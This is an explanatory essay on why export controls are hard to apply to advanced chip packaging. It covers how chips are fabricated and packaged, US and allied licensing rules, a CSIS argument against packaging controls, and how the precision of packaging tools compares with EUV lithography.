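# Why export controls are hard to apply to advanced chip packaging

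## How chips are made, packaged and controlled

Advanced packaging joins several finished pieces of silicon, such as a processor and its memory, into one component that works as a single chip. Every leading AI chip depends on it. Export controls are laws that require exporters to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. Since 2022 the United States, followed by Japan and the Netherlands, has used them to hold back China's production of advanced chips, mostly by restricting the machines that make the silicon rather than those that package it. A common argument is that packaging tools would be a poor target because too many firms in too many countries sell them and packaging demands less precision than making the silicon. Assessing that argument requires knowing how a blank wafer becomes a chip on a circuit board, and what a licence requirement can cover.

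### From blank wafer to tested die

Nvidia's H200 is an AI accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Its package contains one large processor die (a die is one piece of silicon circuitry) and six stacks of memory. The processor die starts as a small patch of a wafer, a thin disk of silicon 30 centimetres across that moves from machine to machine through a fabrication plant, or fab. An advanced chip needs hundreds of process steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

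Most of those steps are part of a cycle that repeats many times. A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching tool then removes the film wherever the pattern has left it exposed. Other tools clean, heat and inspect the wafer between these steps. The early rounds build transistors, and the later ones build the metal wiring that connects them.

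According to IAPS, these machines account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab. A single machine can cost $5–10 million, but an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns, can cost nearly $400 million. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. The previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, prints coarser patterns, although manufacturers can use it to make finer ones by exposing the same layer several times.

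All of this is wafer fabrication, or the front end. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules for commercial goods. Its regulations define the front end as the steps from a blank wafer to a completed one, with the circuits finished but still on the wafer. They classify assembly, test and packaging as back-end steps.

A tester touches each die on the wafer with fine probes and records which ones work. A saw or laser then separates the dies, a step called dicing. Early testing matters much more for a component like the H200 than for a simple chip, because a fault in any one part can ruin the whole package. Suppose each of its seven main parts had a 95% chance of working and nobody tested them beforehand. The chance that all seven worked would be 0.95 to the seventh power, or about 70%, so the manufacturer would throw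 away about three packages in ten, even though most of the parts in them would work. At 99% per part, the chance that all seven work rises to 93%.

### Conventional and advanced packaging

A bare die is fragile, and its contacts are far too small to solder to a circuit board. A conventional package does little more than solve these problems. Stewart Randall, a consultant to technology firms expanding in East Asia, described it in TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, as a container that protects the die, helps carry off heat and connects the die to the board. For decades the industry treated packaging as low-end work and focused mainly on keeping costs down, so packaging plants spread across Asia.

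Advanced packaging also connects dies to one another. The term is loosely defined, and TechNode's list of techniques includes several that have little to do with AI, such as building an antenna into the package. AI chips need packaging dense enough to carry so many short connections between dies that the dies behave almost like one piece of silicon. The two basic arrangements are 2.5D packaging, in which the dies lie side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon or organic material that carries the wiring between them, and 3D packaging, in which the dies are stacked.

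The best-known 2.5D process is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The name follows the order of assembly. TSMC first makes the interposer on a separate wafer, using steps like those in chip fabrication, though the interposer usually has wiring and no transistors. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias, or TSVs, run down into it and will later carry power and signals from top to bottom. TSMC then attaches the processor and memory to this wafer, face down, with tiny solder bumps. According to WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)*, an entry in an online chip reference, the manufacturer next thins the wafer from behind until the ends of the TSVs show, adds larger bumps there, and cuts the assemblies apart. Each assembly is mounted on a substrate, a small and very fine circuit board that spaces the connections widely enough to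 attach to an ordinary board. SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki* lists the remaining steps as encapsulation, adding parts for cooling, and final testing, after which the H200 is a finished component.

CoWoS is older than the AI boom. TSMC has run it in volume since 2012, as TSMC's *CoWoS®*, the company's product page, records. The first customer on its list is Xilinx, a maker of reprogrammable chips. HiSilicon, the chip-design arm of the Chinese company Huawei, appears there in 2014, and Nvidia's GP100 in 2016. The process now comes in three versions, and they differ in the interposer:

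| Version | Interposer | In volume production since |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | One sheet of silicon, up to about 2,700 square millimetres | 2012 |
| CoWoS-R | Layers of polymer and copper | 2023 |
| CoWoS-L | A moulded layer with small silicon bridges where the wiring is densest | 2024 |

The other two versions exist because the first is limited in size. A silicon interposer of 2,700 square millimetres is already 3.3 times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and TSMC recommends the R or L version for anything bigger.

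The H200 also uses 3D packaging, since each of its memory stacks is a pile of memory dies with TSVs running through them. Manufacturers can stack processor dies too. TSMC sells this as SoIC and classes it as a front-end technology because it needs the precision and methods of a leading-edge fab. The line between front end and back end is therefore less clear than it appears in the regulations.

### Why the memory sits beside the processor

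The stacks are high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can pass to the processor in a given time, and AI work uses a great deal of it. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains that when memory is slow, a processor that cost tens of thousands of dollars sits idle while it waits for data.

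A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read essentially all of the model's stored numbers. If these fill 140 gigabytes, the H200's memory, which delivers about 4,800 gigabytes a second, takes about 29 milliseconds to supply them. This limits output to about 34 tokens a second for a single user. A desktop computer's ordinary memory delivers something like 100 gigabytes a second, so the same pass would take 1.4 seconds. Operators can serve many users with each pass, and some model designs read only part of the numbers for each token, but speed still depends on memory bandwidth in both cases.

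HBM is fast mainly because each stack exchanges data with the processor over a thousand or more lines at once, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module. A circuit board cannot carry that many lines from six stacks into one processor, but an interposer can if the memory sits right next to the processor. This is why HBM is used with advanced packaging. CSIS calls the combination of an AI processor, HBM and CoWoS the basic blueprint for all advanced AI chips. It also cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

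### Who does the work

Nvidia designs the H200 but owns no fab. TSMC, a foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), makes the processor die. The HBM comes from other companies, and three dominate the world market: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. The interposer can come from yet another supplier, according to *3DFabric*, an AnandTech article on TSMC's packaging plans. For CoWoS, though, the foundry usually makes the interposer and assembles the whole package.

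Separate firms, called outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), package most of the world's chips. The two largest are ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, and both do a lot of advanced packaging. China's largest, JCET, had 11.3% of the market according to TechNode, and mainland China as a whole had around 38%, the only part of the semiconductor business in which it led.

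Because so many companies are involved, the firm that makes a die may not know what happens to it afterward. The preamble to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule on checks that chipmakers must carry out, describes how a customer could order a die that stays just under a warning threshold, then hire an OSAT to build it into a package whose performance exceeds the legal limit.

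### What an export control is

Outright bans are rare in this field. Exporters usually have to apply for a licence, which the government can grant or refuse. US rules consider an item's technical characteristics, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it (BIS, 2020). The first two are assessed together, so three things can trigger a licence requirement.

One reason an export may need a licence is the item itself. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a code, and a chart that matches codes to countries. If a machine needs a licence for China under the chart, exports of it to any buyer there need one, whatever the buyer's business. The standard example of this country-wide control is EUV lithography machines.

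A licence requirement can also depend on the buyer. The US government publishes an Entity List of organisations it considers a risk, including Huawei. Exporters need a licence to sell these organisations goods that other customers in the same city may be able to buy freely.

A product's intended use can also trigger a licence requirement, depending on what the exporter knows. Under the BIS regulations as they stood in 2024, exporters needed a licence for any product covered by US rules, however ordinary, if they knew it would help to make chips at a Chinese plant producing "advanced-node" chips (for processors, roughly the 16/14-nanometre generation and finer). If they knew that the plant made chips but could not tell whether those chips were advanced, they needed a licence only for a narrower class of semiconductor tools, materials, software and know-how.

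The US controls chipmaking tools in two ways, according to CSIS. Machines useful only for advanced chips fall under country-wide controls, while a much larger set of machines, used for both older and newer chips, falls under controls on particular buyers and uses. Controls on buyers and uses let ordinary trade continue but are easier to evade. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese chipmakers had set up shell companies to deceive American exporters about who was buying.

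How strict a licence requirement is depends on how officials review applications. They approve by default under a presumption of approval, weigh each application on its merits under case-by-case review, and refuse by default under a presumption of denial, which is in effect a ban. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) changed the policy for exports of the H200 and similar chips from the United States to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Its conditions include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, since firms are more likely to apply when the outcome is not largely decided in advance.

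### The controls on chipmaking tools since 2022

The American controls of October 2022 and their later extensions aim to keep China from producing advanced-node chips with either bought or domestically built tools, because such chips can serve military and surveillance purposes as well as AI, according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of item, all for fabrication steps such as deposition, lithography and etching, according to the International Energy Agency's policy record *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*. The Dutch licence requirement, also from 2023, centred on lithography until April 2025, when the government added some measuring and inspection equipment, a change it announced in *Klever export controls on advanced semiconductor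 manufacturing equipment to be tightened* (2025).

### The foreign direct product rule

A Japanese or Korean company selling its own product to China would not normally need permission from the US government. US export rules cover goods in or from the United States, and foreign goods whose American content exceeds a set share of their value, usually 25%. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends them further. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* defines a foreign-made item as subject to US rules if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software. The item is also covered if the plant that made it, or an essential piece of equipment in that plant, is itself such a product.

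In 2020 the US government used a version of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to stop TSMC from making chips designed by Huawei, on the ground that TSMC relied heavily on American equipment. The rule can also apply to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix makes its memory with American machines, which are the direct product of American technology and essential to the plant, so a stack of HBM shipped from South Korea to China can come under US rules even if it has never been in the United States. Whether the sale then needs a licence depends on the item, destination, buyer and use. Advanced HBM going to China has needed one since December 2024, when the same set of amendments extended the FDPR to certain chipmaking tools that merely contain a chip made with American equipment.

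## The argument, and what makes a technology controllable

In October 2024, with new US controls on advanced packaging reportedly under consideration, CSIS published a case against them. Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, start from a general rule: an export control works only while the buyer has no other way to get the goods. Once a domestic firm or a supplier in an unrestricted country can fill the gap, the control mainly costs the exporter sales. In packaging, they argue, buyers already have other ways. Their reasoning comes down to three premises:

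1. Most equipment and materials for advanced packaging are widely available.
2. Packaging processes work at the scale of micrometres, a thousand times coarser than the nanometres of wafer fabrication, so most packaging tools are easier to develop.
3. The suppliers are more diverse than in fabrication tools or chip design, and some of them are Chinese.

Therefore, they conclude, controls by one, two or three governments would work less well on packaging than on fabrication.

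The authors make two exceptions, hybrid bonding (joining the copper on two polished surfaces directly, without solder) and advanced substrates, which they say are both hard to acquire. They still expect packaging controls to have little effect on China, and think they might hurt US firms more than Chinese ones. They would prefer that the government support domestic packaging, for instance through a $1.6 billion federal research programme.

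Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the report. Both sell machines for advanced packaging and stand to lose from controls on it. That is a reason to check the report's premises, which readers can do by finding out who sells a given machine. The prediction that controls would harm US firms is harder to check, and it matches the funders' interest. However, the Congressional Research Service, in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, also warns Congress that controls on goods with foreign sources may both fail and put US firms at a disadvantage.

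The report has better evidence on packaging plants than on packaging tools. Whitney and colleagues note that China had 134 assembly, test and packaging plants in 2021, or 28% of the world total. China therefore has plenty of packaging experience, but a plant can rely on imported machines. The authors say mainly that China's shares are larger in packaging tools than in other kinds of chipmaking equipment. They also leave design software and test equipment to later reports in the series. An advanced package needs both, and much of the design software comes from two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence.

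### What governments ask before they control an item

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty states that agree on common lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. Its members include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Russia. Its criteria for choosing dual-use goods date from 1994, and its *Control Lists* page still includes them alongside the lists that members agreed on in December 2025.

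According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018), to be controlled, an item must first be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Members then consider whether buyers can get it from outside the group, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively. An item that another control regime already covers should normally stay under that regime. China, Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members, so the availability of a comparable machine from any of them counts against a control.

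The CSIS argument is almost entirely about foreign availability. A tool that only one company makes could still fail the other tests. If its specifications resemble those of a machine for ordinary chips, regulators will struggle to write a rule that covers the tool without also covering the ordinary machine. They will also struggle to enforce the rule if the tool is small, cheap and easy to resell.

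American law has a more detailed test of foreign availability. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four conditions:

- The restricted country can actually get the item, either from its own producers or from a third country.
- The source is outside US jurisdiction.
- The item is of comparable quality, which includes its function, technical approach, performance and service life.
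- The quantity is large enough to make the US control ineffective.

If the Commerce Secretary finds that an item meets all four criteria, the national-security licence requirement should normally be removed. The President can keep it on national security grounds, but must then try to negotiate with the governments concerned to end the foreign supply.

BIS's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* explains that a third country's product ordinarily does not count as available if that country belongs to a multilateral control regime and exports the product only under licence. A machine can therefore stop being "available" because the Japanese or Dutch government starts requiring export licences for it, even though the same firms still make it.

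The quantity condition fits AI chips poorly. For a country such as China, it requires only enough of a tool to meet the country's military needs. A few Chinese machines might package all the chips the armed forces want but too few for commercial data centres. The tool would then meet the legal test of foreign availability even though controlling it was still holding back Chinese AI. The regulation is also out of date. It dates from 1996 and still lists Estonia and Romania alongside China as restricted destinations.

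The idea behind BIS's foreign availability procedure has survived several changes in the law. In the 1970s, Congress told the President not to restrict goods that were freely available abroad in comparable quality, unless national security required it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed most of the 1979 law on which BIS's procedure rests, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, but it also requires a process for assessing foreign availability. The act's statement of policy, in the same title, says that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective, but allows them to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests.

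### An etching machine that failed the test

In July 2014 SEMI, the trade association of the chip equipment industry, told the US Bureau of Industry and Security that China was already making a kind of etching machine that American firms needed a licence to sell there. The control covered plasma etchers designed for features of 65 nanometres or less that etched nearly uniformly across the wafer.

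BIS officials went to China and visited a manufacturer of such etchers and a foundry that used a Chinese one. In February 2015 the Commerce Department announced in the Federal Register (2015) that Chinese etchers of comparable quality were available in sufficient quantity, so the control could not achieve its purpose. The department proposed that Wassenaar members drop the etchers from their list. That May, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the etchers eligible for a licence exception. An executive at Applied Materials, which sells etchers, welcomed the finding in Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling*.

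The finding applied to one specification at one date. Japan's 2023 licence requirements include etching equipment, so governments evidently still think some etchers are worth controlling.

### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

Sophistication is how hard a machine is to design and build. Foreign availability is whether the restricted buyer can get a comparable machine from a source outside the control. Sophisticated machines are often hard to get elsewhere because few firms can build them, but Chinese buyers could get the etchers, which were sophisticated enough to work at the nanometre scale, from domestic makers. Conversely, a fairly simple tool may have no maker outside the controlling countries, perhaps because the market was too small to attract one. The premise that packaging works in micrometres concerns sophistication. It makes foreign availability more likely, but confirming that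 availability still requires finding out who sells each tool.

Concentration, meaning how few suppliers share a market, can disappear quickly. According to Whitney and colleagues, one American firm, Wolfspeed, had more than 60% of the world market for silicon carbide wafers (used in power electronics for electric cars) in 2021. China made 0.18 million of these wafers that year, and they cite a forecast that it will make 3.9 million in 2026. A large market share shows whom customers buy from now, but a smaller rival may be able to expand once an export control sends it new customers.

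The location of suppliers also matters for export controls, because five firms in one country answer to a single licensing office, while two firms in different countries may answer to governments that disagree about China.

A chokepoint is an input that the buyer needs and cannot soon replace, and that few suppliers can provide. It requires concentrated supply and a lack of foreign availability, but the input need not be sophisticated. A plain chemical from a single plant could be a chokepoint if competitors needed years to match its purity and win customers' approval.

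### The benchmark: EUV lithography

EUV lithography machines are as close to the ideal target for export controls as anything in the chip industry. They use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and ASML describes the technology as "unique to ASML" on its *EUV lithography systems* page. According to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML draws on 5,100 suppliers.

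EUV lithography easily meets the Wassenaar criteria. No country outside the group sells a comparable machine. Regulators can specify EUV by its wavelength, since even the most advanced DUV machines use 193-nanometre light. Exports are easy to watch because the machines are few, enormous and dependent on the manufacturer's engineers. Liu (2026) reports in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that a rumour that year that China had an ASML EUV machine met with ridicule. EUV also fails the US test of foreign availability, which strengthens the case for controlling it.

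China is trying to change this. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, compared with several hundred in ASML's commercial machines. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimated that it was three to five years from mass production. A light source is also only one part of a lithography machine. Low and colleagues use the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of commercial-scale Chinese EUV production.

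Even losing access to EUV did not stop China's advanced chip production altogether. SMIC, the country's leading foundry, has used older lithography machines to make 7-nanometre processors for Huawei. The loss did raise the cost of such chips and make the next generations much harder to produce. Whether a tool is a chokepoint therefore depends on which product the buyer wants, and in what quantity.

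ASML does not hold the same position in packaging that it holds in EUV. It shipped its first lithography machine for advanced packaging in 2025, and its *Strategic report* advertises the machine as up to four times as productive as existing solutions, so chipmakers already had slower alternatives.

### Why one necessary step can be enough

Every step in a production line is necessary, so the line can produce no more than its most constrained step allows. In a hypothetical packaging line with 40 steps, the tools for 39 are sold openly, and the manufacturer has bought enough of them to process 10,000 wafers a month. For the remaining step, it can get only enough tools to process 500. The line therefore produces 500 wafers a month, and buying more tools for the other 39 steps would not increase output.

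This is a serious problem for the CSIS argument as it stands, because its premises are about *most* packaging tools. Even if they are true of 39 tools in 40, a control on the remaining one might still work.

Chip fabrication in China shows the same pattern. Chinese toolmakers have become substantial suppliers of etching and deposition equipment, but they were aiming to produce only five DUV lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). More Chinese etchers do not make up for missing lithography machines. Likewise, the existence of one packaging tool that China can buy anywhere is very weak evidence of whether controls on packaging could work.

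The argument therefore rules out effective controls only if no necessary step in advanced packaging is a chokepoint. For every step that a Chinese manufacturer cannot skip, there would have to be another supplier, another method, or a good chance of a domestic tool soon.

That claim is harder to prove, but also harder to refute than it may seem. A tool with only two or three makers would refute it only if the product could not be made without the step that uses that tool. TSMC's three versions of CoWoS use different interposers. A manufacturer that could not get tools for large silicon interposers might switch to polymer ones and accept coarser wiring. The control would then lower the quality of the package, which may be worth doing, but it would not stop production.

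Machines already in the country are another difficulty. Whitney and colleagues describe how Chinese firms have stockpiled equipment before new rules took effect. A control on new machines limits how fast a buyer can expand, but it has little effect on existing lines until they need parts or repairs that the control also covers.

It is also uncertain how long a chokepoint would last. In *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools*, Chen (2026) reported in July that China had begun manufacturing immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV. A month earlier, Low and colleagues had given the mid-2030s as their starting point for commercial-scale production. Both can be right, since making a few machines is far short of commercial-scale production, but a chokepoint can start to weaken well before it disappears.

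Controls may speed up Chinese innovation. An employee of a leading US semiconductor company told the CSIS authors that the October 2022 rules had poured "jet fuel" on it. The premise about micrometres matters most to their case here. If packaging tools really are easier to develop, a chokepoint in packaging should be shorter-lived than one in lithography, and the government imposing the control gets fewer years of delay in return for the lost sales.

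The CSIS argument is therefore much stronger against broad controls on packaging than against a narrow control on one or two steps. The authors object to controlling packaging "broadly", but their conclusion covers new packaging controls in general, and they never explain why the two exceptions should not be targets. They could have argued that hybrid bonding was not yet necessary, since by their own account only a few products used it at scale in 2024, while CoWoS, which they place a step below it, was already critical for AI data centres.

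## The process steps and what working in micrometres implies

Whitney and colleagues infer from the micrometre scale of packaging that most of its tools are easier to develop. A micrometre (µm) is a thousandth of a millimetre, and a human hair is roughly 70 µm thick. Several steps in a packaging line are that coarse. Others also have dimensions in micrometres but are difficult for reasons that have little to do with size. For example, thin silicon tends to crack and large packages tend to bend.

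### A 2.5D package, step by step

The line starts with a silicon wafer that will become interposers. An etching machine cuts holes partway through the wafer for the through-silicon vias (TSVs), usually with the Bosch process. *Research of Vertical via Based on Silicon, Ceramic and Glass*, a 2023 review, describes this process, in which the machine alternates between etching the silicon and coating the walls of the hole to keep it vertical. The holes are 12 µm wide and 110 µm deep in the samples for *The impact of sidewall copper grain condition on thermo-mechanical behaviors of TSVs*.

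Each hole then needs an insulating layer (about 0.64 µm of silicon dioxide in those samples), a metal barrier that keeps copper out of the silicon, and a thin seed layer of copper. A plating bath grows copper from the seed until the hole is full, and a polishing machine removes the excess. If the copper closes the mouth of a hole too early, it leaves a void inside. Filling takes more time and money than any other TSV step, according to the study *Through-Silicon via Device Non-Destructive Defect Evaluation Using Ultra-High-Resolution Acoustic Microscopy System*.

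Manufacturers make the interposer's wiring with much the same cycle of deposition, lithography and etching that fabs use for chips. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (Hu, Liang et al., TSMC, 2023) reports copper lines as narrow as 0.8 µm, with equally wide spaces between them, on the silicon bridges in CoWoS-L. Plating copper over a polymer gives lines of 2 µm. TSMC (2021) listed 0.4 µm for another of its packaging processes. Chipmakers were already printing 0.8 µm features around 1990.

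A plating machine then builds the microbumps, tiny solder-tipped contacts that will join the dies to the interposer. Hu and colleagues give the microbumps' pitch, the distance between the centres of adjacent bumps, as about 30 to 60 µm. All the bumps on a die must be nearly the same height, because a short one may not touch the surface opposite.

At this point the wafer is still about 775 µm thick, and the TSVs reach only about 100 µm into it. A grinder removes most of the silicon from the back, and etching and polishing then expose the copper. Amkor (2018) thins such wafers to 100 µm or less, about the thickness of office paper. A disk that thin and 30 centimetres across would bend or crack in the machines, so Amkor bonds it to a temporary carrier, works on the back, and then removes the carrier. The grinder has to keep the thickness even to within a few micrometres, or some TSVs stay buried.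 In CoWoS, TSMC attaches the dies before thinning the wafer, so the dies and the resin around them help support it.

Dicing machines cut the processor and memory dies out of other wafers, along lanes usually less than 100 µm wide. Small cracks at the edges matter more than the exact position of the cut, because they can spread when the finished chip heats up and cools down.

A bonding machine picks up each die, compares alignment marks on the die and the interposer wafer, and sets the die face down on its bumps. Heat melts the solder. At a pitch of about 40 µm, the machine must place the die with an error of less than 1 µm, according to SemiWiki.

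A dispenser then applies liquid resin along the edge of the die. Capillary action draws the resin into the gap underneath, which is a few tens of micrometres high. Once the resin hardens, it spreads mechanical stress over all the joints. A moulding press encloses the dies in a tougher resin, hundreds of micrometres thick.

After a saw separates the modules, another bonding machine attaches each one to its substrate with larger solder bumps, at a pitch of 90 or 130 µm in TSMC's 2021 figures. Throughout the line, cameras check positions, X-rays and sound waves reveal hidden voids, and electrical tests find broken connections.

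EUV lithography is the benchmark for precision in fabrication. The first generation of EUV machines can print features as small as 13 nanometres (nm), according to Middleton's *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography* (2024), and the newest generation reaches 8 nm, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*. Fabs also need very low overlay, which is the error in placing one printed layer over another. Van Gerven's *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* gives an overlay of 0.9 nm for a recent EUV machine, and van Gerven's *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (2025) gives 0.7 nm for the newest. Overlay is 35 nm on the XT:260, ASML's lithography machine for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML launches revolutionary lithography scanner for advanced 3D packaging*.

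| Step | Typical figure in 2.5D packaging | Nearest figure in leading-edge fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Etch and fill TSVs | Holes 12 µm wide and 110 µm deep | Features 8–13 nm wide |
| Pattern the wiring | Lines 0.4–2 µm wide | Lines 8–13 nm wide |
| Align printed layers | 35 nm | 0.7–0.9 nm |
| Form microbumps | Pitch of 30–60 µm | Wires with a pitch of about 26 nm |
| Thin the wafer | 100 µm or less | Wafer stays about 775 µm thick |
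| Dice | Lanes tens of µm wide | No such step |
| Place and bond dies | Within 1 µm | 0.7–0.9 nm between printed layers |
| Fill the gaps | Gaps a few tens of µm high | Insulating films a few nm thick |
| Mould | Resin hundreds of µm thick | No such step |
| Attach to the substrate | Pitch of 90–130 µm | No such step |
| Inspect | Voids of about 1 µm or more | Defects of tens of nm or less |

### What sets the smallest printable feature

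ASML gives the formula for the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how much light the optics can collect. The coefficient k₁ depends on the manufacturing process. Engineers work to lower it, but it cannot go below 0.25.

The XT:260 uses light with a wavelength of 365 nm, according to Techzine's *First ASML scanner for advanced packaging delivered*. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:260* lists a numerical aperture of up to 0.35 and a resolution of 400 nm with optional equipment. Those figures imply a k₁ of about 0.38:

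0.38 × 365 nm / 0.35 ≈ 400 nm

For a first-generation EUV machine, ASML gives a wavelength of 13.5 nm and a numerical aperture of 0.33. A 13 nm feature then implies a k₁ of about 0.32:

0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 13 nm

The packaging machine's smallest feature is about 31 times as large, and the difference in wavelength alone accounts for a factor of 27. Even at the physical limit of k₁, the XT:260 could not print features smaller than about 260 nm.

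Changing the wavelength means changing almost the whole machine. A mercury lamp produces 365 nm light, and glass lenses can focus it. An EUV machine generates 13.5 nm light from a tin plasma and has to direct it with mirrors in a vacuum, because air and glass both absorb it. The scale argument is therefore strongest for lithography. Raaijmakers (2025), in *ASML’s XT260 i-line scanner set to become most advanced litho system*, calls the packaging machine's technology mature and counts about ten companies competing to supply packaging lithography.

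ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:400L* describes a machine for ordinary chipmaking that uses the same sort of lamp as the XT:260 but prints finer features, at 220 nm. By the formula, this takes a numerical aperture of at least 0.41. One reason to use a smaller aperture in packaging is that it gives a greater depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp. Depth of focus is at best roughly the wavelength divided by the square of the numerical aperture, which is about 3 µm for the XT:260 at its sharpest setting, nearly 6 µm at its coarsest, and about 0.12 µm for the EUV machine.

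Packaging needs that extra depth because its wafers are uneven. The XT:260 accepts wafers up to 1.7 millimetres thick and, according to Tom's Hardware, wafers warped by a millimetre. It can also align to marks through the silicon. A rival would probably find its optics easier to match than its wafer handling and alignment.

### What a finer pitch buys

If connections form a square grid, the number in each square millimetre is 1/pitch², with the pitch in millimetres, so halving the pitch gives four times as many connections. According to SemiWiki, TSMC has offered the three stacking pitches in the table, and the finest two don't use solder bumps.

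| Pitch | Connections per square millimetre | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 130 µm | 59 | Interposer to substrate |
| 40 µm | 625 | Die to interposer |
| 16 µm | 3,900 | TSMC's finest bumps for stacking dies |
| 9 µm | 12,300 | TSMC's first stacking without bumps |
| 6 µm | 27,800 | Stacking without bumps, in production in 2025 |
| 1 µm | 1,000,000 | For comparison |

A thousand data connections to an HBM stack would take up 17 square millimetres of the processor die at a pitch of 130 µm, but only 1.6 at 40 µm. The interposer also has to carry a wire for each connection. With wires and spaces of 0.8 µm, a thousand wires fit along 1.6 millimetres of the die's edge in a single layer. With 2 µm wires and spaces, they take up 4 millimetres, still well short of the roughly 11 millimetres along one side of an HBM stack. Real layouts need extra wires for shielding, but they can also use more layers. This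 helps explain how TSMC can sell CoWoS-R, whose polymer interposer has 2 µm wires, for connecting processors to HBM. A manufacturer without the finest wiring tools can therefore still build a useful AI package.

Finer pitches require better alignment. A tolerance of 1 µm at a 40 µm pitch is one fortieth of the pitch. The same proportion would be 150 nm at a 6 µm pitch and 25 nm at a 1 µm pitch, the last of which is tighter than the overlay of ASML's packaging machine. Connections measured in micrometres therefore range from those that a fairly ordinary machine can make to those that need placement precision closer to that of a fab.

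More connections also cannot improve the transistors themselves. In *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check*, Kuo (2026) reports that Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for ASML's EUV machines, said advanced packaging can raise overall chip performance but cannot fully replace the advantages of EUV. Zeiss has an interest in saying so, but the point follows from what packaging does.

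### Why coarse dimensions can still be hard

When TSMC was developing CoWoS, it was also bringing in 28-nanometre chip production, with features far smaller than anything on an interposer. It still had what Ho (2026), in *Behind CoWoS (part 1)*, calls a "0% yield crisis". Yield is the share of products that work. Ho's account, based on an interview with former TSMC packaging executive Shin-Puu Jeng, traces the crisis to the thin interposer. TSMC and its first customer, Xilinx, had to find new methods before they could make the product at all. This suggests that a firm able to work in nanometres can still find it hard to work in micrometres.

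A machine may have to place a feature much more accurately than the feature's size suggests. A microbump may be 20 µm wide and still need to land within 1 µm of its target. Rotation makes this harder for large dies. On a die of 26 by 33 mm, the corners are 21 mm from the centre, so rotating the die by a hundredth of a degree moves each corner by 3.7 µm. Even so, a tolerance of 1 µm is about a thousand times looser than the overlay tolerance of an EUV machine, and the placement machine does not have to print anything.

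Heat causes a problem that has no close parallel in wafer fabrication. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree of warming, and a typical organic substrate by about 15. When a manufacturer solders a silicon interposer 58 millimetres long to such a substrate and both cool by 200 degrees, an unattached substrate would shrink about 70 µm more than the interposer between the centre and either end. The solder holds the two together, so the whole assembly bends, which engineers call warpage.

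According to *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025), warpage can crack dies and misalign connections, and it cannot be controlled in conventional packages beyond a certain size. Glass interposers cost much less to make than silicon ones, but the same paper puts their warpage ten times higher. Warpage also affects chip design. *ATMPlace* (2025), a method for choosing where to place dies on an interposer, accounts for both warpage and temperature.

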